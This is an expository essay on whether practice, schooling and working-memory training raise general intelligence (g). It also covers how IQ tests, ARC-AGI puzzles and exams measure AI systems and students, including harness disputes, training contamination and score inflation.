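Van der Maas and colleagues use thermometers and economic indices to illustrate the difference between a cause and a summary. A dozen cheap thermometers in a room will give correlated readings because temperature affects them all. Heating the room will raise every reading, while holding a thumb on one bulb will raise only that one. An economic index summarises the performance of many companies without causing it, and can rise only if some of them do better.

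If g is like temperature, a person who wants more intelligence should look for whatever raises g, and scores on every test should then rise in proportion to the test's g loading. Raising g by half a standard deviation would raise scores on the four tests in the table by 0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations. If g is like an economic index, there may be nothing general to train. Under Thomson's theory, practice would improve scores only on tests that use the trained bonds. Under mutualism, a lasting improvement in one ability would also raise the others a little. In the example of the child, raising the first limit from 10 to 11 would raise the first ability by about 1.04 and the second by 0.21.

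A calculated g score can rise in any of these cases. If somebody practised repeating digits backwards until their score rose by 2 standard deviations, the formula would raise their calculated g by 0.7 standard deviations, or nearly 11 IQ points, even if they did no better on the other three tests. Researchers who want to know whether training has raised g therefore have to look at the pattern of gains across tests as well as the total.

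### Practice and coaching

Te Nijenhuis and colleagues combined 64 studies, with 26,990 people in total, in which people took IQ tests more than once, some of them with coaching in between. After statistical corrections, the correlation between the tests' gains and their g loadings was −1.0 (te Nijenhuis, 2014). The less a test had to do with g, the more people improved on it. For example, tests with g loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 might show gains of 2, 3 and 4 points. A rise in g would produce the opposite pattern. The negative correlation doesn't mean that g fell, though, since all the scores in this example went up.

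A perfect correlation is suspicious in real data, and this one is partly due to the corrections. Other researchers have criticised the method, as Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015) note in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*. Estrada's team used a more direct method, fitting a statistical model to individual students' scores and checking whether a change in a common factor could explain the gains.

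The 477 psychology students in the study took four reasoning tests twice, four weeks apart, answering the odd-numbered questions the first time and the even-numbered ones the second. In between, 170 students practised memory tasks, 114 practised speed and attention tasks, and 193 did no training. All three groups improved by the same amount, so the practice added nothing to the effect of having taken the tests before. The students' ranking on g also stayed almost exactly the same, with correlations of at least 0.97 between their g before and after.

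| Test | Loading compared with spatial test | Observed gain in points | Gain expected from g alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 0.21 | 2.72 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.61 | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.70 |

The last column shows the gains we would expect if g had risen just enough to explain the gain on the spatial test. Estrada and colleagues conclude that a common factor can't explain the gains, mainly, it seems, because students hardly improved at abstract reasoning. The gains on the other three tests are fairly close to the expected pattern. Everyone took the even-numbered questions second, so if those were harder on the abstract test, they could have hidden a gain there. But the group that did nothing improved as much as the others, and few people would believe that taking the tests once before made the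 students more intelligent.

Practice of this kind does little harm to selection if everyone gets it, but if only some people do, they move up the ranking and the rest move down.

### Working-memory training

Training working memory seems more promising than practising IQ questions. If process overlap theory is right, working memory draws on general processes that also limit performance on many other tasks, so improving those processes should improve reasoning too. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training working memory had raised people's scores on tests of fluid intelligence. Their participants practised dual n-back, a demanding task in which they followed two streams of items at once and had to notice when an item matched one from several steps earlier.

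Later reviews, which Estrada and colleagues summarise, were less encouraging. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme combined the available studies and found gains on tasks similar to the training but none on less similar ones. Another review, which covered only n-back training, found an average gain on fluid intelligence tests of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. Its studies had samples of 3 to 30 people, too few to check whether a common factor had changed. A 3.6-point gain would be useful if reasoning itself had improved, but scores on a reasoning test can rise for other reasons, as they did for Estrada's students who had done no training.

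### Years of schooling

School has a much larger effect than the memory tasks had on Estrada's students. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with 615,812 people. More intelligent children tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect. The paper used three kinds of study designed to avoid this.

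| Comparison | Estimated gain from one more year |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the school-leaving age | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff for starting school | 5.2 points |

The average across all the estimates is 3.4 points a year. Nobody knows whether later years of school add as much as earlier ones, so it isn't safe to multiply this by twelve and credit school with about 41 points. The largest estimate is also the least certain. It assumes that the effect of age within a school year continues in a straight line beyond the cutoff, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that tested whether these gains last into adulthood. Many of the tests behind this estimate covered material that schools teach directly, such as reading and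 arithmetic, and the gain on those tests was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others.

The smallest estimate may also be too high. Suppose two children score 110 at age ten and only one later goes to university. Because abler children are more likely to go, that child is more likely to have scored below their true ability. Any difference in their adult scores will then look like an effect of university, although part of it already existed at age ten. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in one of the datasets, from a British study of people born in 1970. They also corrected for the adult numeracy test being too easy to measure further improvement in some people. The estimated effect of a year of higher education fell to 0.4 IQ points. This result comes from one dataset and treats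 numeracy as equivalent to intelligence, but the problem with childhood scores applies to all studies of this type.

The most trustworthy estimates of how schooling affects IQ seem to come from changes in the school-leaving age. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory school in different districts at different times, essentially at random, and researchers compared the IQ scores of more than 100,000 men when they reached military service. Each extra year of school raised scores by about 3.7 points.

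### Did schooling raise g?

Ritchie, Bates and Deary used their Scottish group to test what schooling improves. They controlled for IQ at age 11 and compared three models of how years of education affected scores on the ten tests at age 70. In the first model, education raised g, which in turn raised the test scores. In the second, education raised both g and scores on some individual tests. In the third, it raised scores on individual tests but not g.

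The researchers scored the models by a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra assumptions. Lower scores are better, and the model with effects on individual tests only had the lowest, at 53,496, compared with 53,506 for the mixture and 53,515 for g alone. They conclude that education improves specific skills without raising g.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. All three models fitted the data well, and when Ritchie and colleagues adjusted all ten tests for childhood IQ, the last model's advantage over the mixture shrank from about 10 to 1.8. Education also predicted better scores on seven of the ten tests, including story memory, speed and pattern puzzles. The three exceptions all tested working memory: repeating digits backwards, repeating a sequence of positions, and reordering letters and numbers. If g is only a summary of many abilities, a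 gain on seven tests out of ten is close to what people mean by becoming more intelligent.

Results for working memory are different in children. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, compared 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory as well as fluid and crystallised intelligence. Perhaps the effect on working memory is temporary. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they tested for a general benefit half a century after the education had ended, and that one could have existed earlier in life and disappeared by age 70.

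School could also raise fluid test scores without changing reasoning itself. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge can improve people's strategies and test-taking skills. Both would raise scores on several tests at once, which could look like a rise in g.

### Gains that fade

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob note that the effects of targeted programmes such as preschool have tended to fade by early adulthood. A temporary gain in either general ability (g) or test skills would disappear in this way, so the fading doesn't settle whether the programmes raised g for a while. The children may not have lost anything, because IQ is a rank, and a child who keeps learning at the normal rate will fall back towards 100 if other children catch up.

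The effect of ordinary schooling seems to last longer. In the studies of changes in the school-leaving age, the estimated gain was 1.7 points at age 18 and 2.4 at age 71, which was not a significant difference. But the estimated gain fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83 in the studies that adjusted for earlier scores.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that longer schooling may lead to more complex jobs, which keep people's abilities in use. Mutualism offers a similar explanation, in which abilities settle at levels that depend only on their limits and on how much they strengthen one another. A programme that improved a child's vocabulary without changing either would produce a gain that later vanished, while a lasting change in the child's surroundings could raise the limits.

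### The Flynn effect

Whole populations also improved on IQ tests over the last half of the twentieth century, a trend that psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn. It doesn't appear in ordinary scores, because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test's norms. Researchers measure it by scoring a later generation against an earlier generation's norms. If today's average candidate scored 110 on a grandparent's norms, the average grandparent would score about 90 on today's.

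The gains between generations, like the gains from practice, don't follow g closely. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* combined 11 sets of results from 16,663 people and found a correlation of −0.38 between a test's gain and its g loading. *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands* also found small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch sets of tests.

These results are weak evidence that general intelligence rose, but particular abilities may have really improved, and longer schooling could explain some of that improvement. Part of the rise may come from guessing. According to te Nijenhuis, the correlation moved to −0.82 when researchers corrected one dataset for increased guessing on the harder questions. On twenty multiple-choice questions with five options each, someone who guesses every answer will get four right on average, while an equally able person who leaves them blank will get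 none. If willingness to guess differs between generations, the test lacks measurement invariance, because equal scores no longer mean equal ability.

### The value of specific gains

Ritchie and colleagues argue that better memory or reasoning can help people in further study, at work and in everyday life, whether or not g changes. In their preferred model, education was most strongly linked to remembering stories. Someone who can remember more of what they hear will benefit at a doctor's appointment, even if they are no better at repeating digits backwards.

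This argument works better for schooling than for practice on the tests themselves, because learning to read well is useful even if it never shows up in an IQ score. Learning the format of a pattern puzzle does little for a student except raise their score, and may let them take a place from somebody abler.

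## IQ tests and ARC-AGI puzzles given to AI systems

Practising the format of an IQ test can raise a person's score by a few points. A programmer can go further and write software that handles only the format. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average. The undergraduate project took roughly a quarter of a semester's work.

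The program looks for a stock phrase, such as a request for the next number in a sequence, and then checks the numbers against a few familiar rules, such as adding the same amount each time or adding the previous two numbers. For word puzzles, it searches a list of 25,143 words. If a question asks for two letters that complete "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt", the program can find "re", which makes "wire" and "rent". It can't do picture puzzles, follow directions or pick the odd one out. On those questions Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for guessing, so a question with four options earned a quarter of a mark. They also retyped most of the questions, because a small change in format could make the program fail.

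The program averaged 96 over twelve tests. Its best score was 112.5, on one of Hans Eysenck's tests, and its worst was 59. If a person's scores on two IQ tests differed by more than 50 points, a psychologist would suspect a mistake in one of them. The program's scores differed because some tests relied on number patterns and others on language and general knowledge.

### From a score to an ability

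In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to have their systems take a set of human intelligence tests and get "an actual IQ score". He doubted anybody would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the undergraduate program had more or less done this eight years earlier, and that its success was a reason to doubt the tests.

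When psychologists treat an IQ score as evidence of general ability, they rely on an argument like this:

1. This person answered these questions well.
2. People who answer such questions well tend to do well at many other mental tasks.
3. So this person will probably do well at many other mental tasks.

The evidence for the second premise, the positive manifold, comes from testing people, so it doesn't cover the program. The conclusion is also false for the program, which can continue a number series but can't follow directions.

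Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think it would be difficult to establish the second premise for machines because machines have no normative population, meaning a group whose results show what is usual. A machine behaves however its programmers can make it behave, so somebody could write one that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. A test's g loading also depends on who took the test. Completing a series has a high g loading in people, yet a short program does it well. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low one, since people do it without thinking, but in 2012 websites were using distorted letters to keep programs out.

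Human tests also leave out basic abilities that nearly all adults have but a machine might lack. An ordinary IQ test, for example, doesn't check whether an adult can recognise a cup or remember the instructions for a minute.

Psychologists could respond by choosing questions that the program fails. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to find new questions. Each new test would separate people from the machines of that year, as the distorted letters did, but it wouldn't necessarily measure intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo prefer questions whose difficulty is calculated, as in the C-Test, which uses sequences of known complexity. But they admit that the undergraduate program did slightly better than people on the C-Test too. Even if we know exactly how complex a question is, we can't infer from a machine's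 correct answer what else it can do.

Language models are better candidates for IQ tests than this program because nobody wrote them for a particular question format, and one model can both translate a letter and explain a chemical reaction. The second premise may hold among language models, but only evidence from language models could show that.

### TrackingAI's public and private tests

TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's website, publishes IQ scores for language models. It uses an online test of 35 pattern puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society. OpenAI's o1 got 25 of them right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Because these puzzles may have been in the models' training data, Lott wrote another set and kept it offline. TAO Daily describes o3's score on the public test as a rolling average of seven runs. Averaging reduces random error,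 so the score should be fairly reliable, but averaging can't make the test valid for machines.

In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. A year later, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) put the top public score at 145, shared by xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, which covers a different site that places models on the IQ scale, gives the same figure. The top public score may not have risen steadily, since Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives 147 for the older GPT-5.2 Pro. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 became the first model to score above 130 on the private test, with 136, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

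The 20-point gap between o3's two scores might be a sign of contamination, but the private test could also be harder. Comparing scores on the private test over time avoids this problem. Those scores rose from 116 to 136 in fifteen months. Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the rise, although TrackingAI has to send its questions to the companies' computers whenever it tests their models. More likely, models improved at this kind of puzzle.

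A person with an IQ of 136 is in the top 1 per cent of the population and will probably do well in further study. The same score doesn't justify that kind of prediction about GPT-5.6. ETtoday cautions that the score mainly reflects abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, and doesn't fully represent factual accuracy, tool use or long-term planning.

### One model with two IQs

A test has measurement invariance if equal scores mean equal ability in every group. This is usually hard to check because nobody can observe ability directly. TrackingAI's lists make it easier, because they include some models twice, once for puzzles shown as images and once for puzzles described in words. If both versions measured a model's general intelligence, its two scores should be about the same.

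In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly scored an IQ of 145 on the Mensa test when the questions were given as images and 73 when they were given as text. In people, 145 is exceptionally high and 73 is in the bottom 4 per cent. The two scores can't both mean for the model what they would mean for a person, and the scores alone don't show which is misleading. Part of the difficulty is that the test's norms come from people who looked at pictures. To calculate a proper IQ for the text version, researchers would first have to give that version to people.

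The gap between the text-only and vision versions has changed over time, so adding a fixed number of points to one version wouldn't correct for it. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) reports that the top ten models on TrackingAI's list in June 2025 were all text-only, with the vision models ranked lower. In July 2026, ETtoday reported a score of 136 for GPT-5.6 both with and without vision, though this was on the private test.

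*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found similar unevenness. Commercial and open-source models showed very high verbal reasoning but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. An IQ score hides such gaps by averaging over them. This matters less for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated, than for a model that might do very well on one half of a test and very badly on the other.

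### ARC puzzles: learning a rule from examples

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1) in 2019 to test learning rather than knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The candidate has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. In this made-up puzzle, 0 is the background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

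```
Example input      Example output
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0          0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0          0 3 6 3 0
0 3 3 3 0          0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0

New input          New output
3 3 3 3 0          ?
3 0 0 3 0
3 3 3 3 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 3 3
```

The rule is to fill any space that the green squares enclose, so the answer has two magenta squares in its second row. A real puzzle usually has several example pairs, and its grids can be as large as 30 by 30. Solving it requires basic notions such as inside and outside, which the designers expect everybody to have, but no schooling. The designers also make every puzzle different, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another.

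Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), official scores come from private puzzles that developers can't see. The foundation uses one private set to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and a more tightly guarded set for competitions.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that kept training during the test on each puzzle's own examples scored 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The foundation tried the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure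 all of them were solvable. ARC Prize reported that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24 per cent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

Commercial models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 reportedly scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. By then the foundation had released a third version of the benchmark.

### ARC-AGI-3 and efficiency of action

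ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

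New games also have to differ from one another. The designers' practical test for this resembles Legg and Hutter's use of program length. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 25 public games are easier and serve as a demonstration, while the 110 private ones use mostly different mechanics.

For each level that a system completes, its score is

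level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game.

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
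|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | not completed | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not reached | 0% | 5 |

This system's score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) ÷ 15, or 15 per cent, although it completed three of the five levels. Because each action counts, the score penalises a system for trying things at random until something works, but not for thinking, however long or expensive.

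The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A person who finished every level but took 44 per cent more actions than the human baseline would get that score.

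At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep.

### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, passes on the model's moves and determines what the model can remember. The foundation originally wanted to test models without a harness, apart from a short prompt to tell the model that it was playing a game and should try to win. It reasoned that future general intelligence won't need outside help designed for each task.

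The foundation had some evidence for this position. It hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0.0 on another. The foundation concluded that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. It also released its own harness, which scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

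OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official set-up was lowering its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The set-up also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise a long history instead of cutting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT, so they aren't specific to these games.

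The foundation now reports results both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter also uses the memory features that the model's developer has built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on one of the private sets:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
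| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort has little effect on the score with the Provider Adapter but a large effect with the Standard harness, where, oddly, a little reasoning did worse than none.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for all of them. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7, which is still remarkable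 for two models released within months of each other.

A score with a custom harness is harder to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents makes the harness it used. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, where replaying someone else's recorded moves can score 100 per cent, so the claim is weak evidence about how well Opus 5 learns.

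Perception may also affect the score, along with learning and memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception and not on planning. A person sees coloured shapes, but a model may receive a grid of numbers and have to work out the shapes. The foundation thinks that perception isn't what limits the models, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1 per cent on one game with the right harness. This result doesn't rule out perception as the limit, because a hand-built harness might help a model interpret the grid as well as plan. If perception is the obstacle, the early scores understated how well models could learn.

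EconoTimes (2026) still reported Astra's two scores at the end of October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) ranked in late November.

### Training on similar puzzles

ARC scores may have risen because developers trained their models on similar puzzles. A developer without access to the private puzzles can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, and most of the private ones would resemble at least one of them.

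The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests ARC data was well represented in its training. It doesn't show how much that training raised the model's score, but it makes the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores from 3.0 to 92.5 per cent hard to interpret.

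A model that has practised on coloured grids really can solve similar puzzles, so such training isn't cheating in itself, but the skill may be as narrow as that of the students who practised repeating digits. Chollet's definition would count this practice against a system. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken within the game, so it doesn't penalize any amount of earlier practice.

The third version is better protected than the first two because its private games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. A developer could still build thousands of imitation games with its own mechanics to train on, which the foundation recognises as a form of overfitting. ARC Prize's account of Astra's results doesn't cover what games OpenAI used in training. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's skill came from practice at this kind of game.

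### Search and its cost

Another explanation is that models find answers through extensive trial and error. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the main idea of that year's competition as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a program for a puzzle and revises it using feedback on how well it works. Some entries used an evolutionary algorithm, with the puzzle's examples supplying the fitness function. A program that turns every example input into the right output probably implements the puzzle's rule, though it may implement a different rule that also fits the examples.

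People also try ideas and reject them, so a search of this kind could be part of learning. But a person who solves a puzzle on the third idea has probably understood it better than a system that needed ten thousand, and the first two versions of ARC give both the same mark for a right answer.

ARC-AGI-3 penalizes trial and error in the game. Its designers also checked that random play would rarely complete a level, with an acceptance threshold of one success in 10,000 attempts. But a model that has worked out the rules can try any number of moves in its own reasoning, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* points out that internal computation doesn't affect the score. In a separate experiment, Astra searched this way when it had access to a programming tool. For the maze with guards, it wrote three programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, respectively.

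With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored slightly higher in a high-effort run that cost $18,817 than in a run with no reasoning that cost $23,457, so spending more on computing does not always raise the score. Both runs were expensive compared with people. The high-effort run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. A measure that counted money as well as actions would rank people well ahead.

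### What Astra's result supports

A model needs to know some of the rules to search in its own reasoning, and Astra had to discover them by playing. It seems to have done this very efficiently. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, and it now says this was wrong for the best models. Once these models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

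Astra's notes also suggest that it understood the games. It invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. A player who had only memorised a sequence of moves would not need such notes.

The evidence therefore suggests a real gain in learning unfamiliar games of this type, and training on similar games may well have helped. Results on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether the gain extends to learning a trade or a new branch of mathematics. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

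Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to choosing tests that people pass and machines fail also applies to the ARC series. The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and it moves to a new version when AI systems catch up. A low score on the current version shows that the gap exists. Systems that score high have closed it, but other gaps may remain that the test was not designed to find.

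Developers also have more reason than before to aim at these tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores for their models in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The first version remained difficult for about five years. The reported 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 came about sixteen months after its release, and Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 came after about six months. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, where correct answers may be much harder to write down.

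## Examinations, for students and for AI systems

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to avoid school knowledge, whereas exams test it deliberately and courses are meant to prepare students for them. A high mark is therefore hard to interpret, because it can come from learning the subject or from learning the exam. Education researchers have spent decades trying to distinguish the two, and AI researchers now run very similar experiments.

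### A few questions standing for a syllabus

No exam can cover a whole subject, so examiners ask about a small part of it and draw conclusions about the rest. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine editor who wants to hire interns with good vocabularies. According to *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (Eduwonkette, 2008), a typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, but the editor's test has room for only 40. The editor chooses words such as "feckless", which only some applicants know, because words that everybody knows, such as "travel", or that hardly anybody knows, such as "vilipend", wouldn't help to tell applicants apart.

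Suppose there are 10,000 words of this moderate difficulty and one applicant knows 6,000 of them. A test of 40 of these words, chosen at random, takes a few minutes and gives a decent estimate of how many she knows. She will get 24 right on average, and about three times in four her score will be between 21 and 27.

Now suppose somebody gets hold of the list and teaches all 40 words to every applicant on the way in. This applicant learns 16 new words and scores 40. Her vocabulary has grown from 6,000 words to 6,016, but the editor would estimate from her score that she knows all 10,000. The test hasn't changed, and she does know the words on it, but the editor can no longer use them to estimate how many of the other 9,960 she knows. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in what the test is supposed to measure.

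Exams, like IQ tests, rely on a second assumption, that people who can answer the questions can usually do related things that no exam tests. A student who passes a statistics exam, for example, can probably spot a misleading graph in a newspaper, but the assumption may fail for machines.

Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Working more effectively, teaching more and working harder should all produce real learning, unless a school takes them too far, and cheating produces none. The effects of reallocation, alignment and coaching depend on how teachers carry them out. Reallocation means moving time towards the topics on the test. If a maths test is mostly about algebra, a teacher who drops geometry to spend more time on algebra will raise pupils' scores, and the pupils will know more algebra but less geometry. Alignment means matching both lessons and tests to official standards,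 and Koretz regards it as reallocation under another name. Coaching focuses on details of the test itself, for example by teaching pupils to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Reallocation alone does teach pupils the tested material, but coaching can raise their marks by more than their knowledge of it has improved.

Eduwonkette quotes a story from Koretz's book about a school principal who defended teaching to the test by saying that the test covered important knowledge and skills. Koretz calls this nonsense, and says he has a hunch about what he would find if he could give her pupils a different test, as he had already done elsewhere.

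### The same pupils on a different test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American school district that they agreed not to name. The district used a commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

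The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a pupil in the seventh month of third grade, which is roughly when the district held its tests.

| Year and test | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C (the official test at the time) | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B (the new official test) | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C (given by the researchers) | 3.8 |

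Performance on the old test had fallen by about four months of schooling, even though official scores had recovered after dipping when the test changed. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the two tests' norms, the median school in 1990 was about six months behind its official result, and one school was more than three years behind.

To check whether pupils simply hadn't tried very hard on a test that had no consequences, the researchers gave another group of pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The median maths scores were 4.9 on the official version and 4.8 on the other. Practice could have hidden some loss of effort, but a large loss seems unlikely. The result also suggests that pupils had done more than memorise the official questions, and had learned something that worked on any version of Test B but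 not on other tests of the same subject.

The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as Test B but more varied types of question, and adjusted for its greater difficulty using results from two other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower on it than on Test B in maths, and three months lower in reading. The evidence for reading is more mixed, though, because the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C in 1990.

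*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and largely consists of this experiment, in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, a joke applied to American schools from the 1980s, when almost every state reported above-average results. It suggests that educators were cheating, but cheating is unlikely to explain a gap of six months. Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheat in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary-school classrooms each year, and that small increases in the incentives produce noticeably more cheating. Cheating at about that rate would hardly affect the median school.

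In 1996–97, Chicago began to hold its schools and pupils accountable for test results. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that maths and reading scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends in the city and with other large Midwestern cities. Among younger pupils, though, the policy did not raise scores on a state exam that had no consequences. After analysing individual questions, Jacob attributed the gains on the official test to test-specific skills and greater effort.

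Effort is an awkward case because a pupil who tries harder gets a more accurate score, if we define achievement the way Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence, by the most a person can do. The state exam could then have underestimated what pupils knew, which would explain some of the gap between the two exams. The other responses Jacob found are harder to defend. Teachers put more pupils into special education, made more of them repeat a year, and spent less time on science and social studies, which counted for less.

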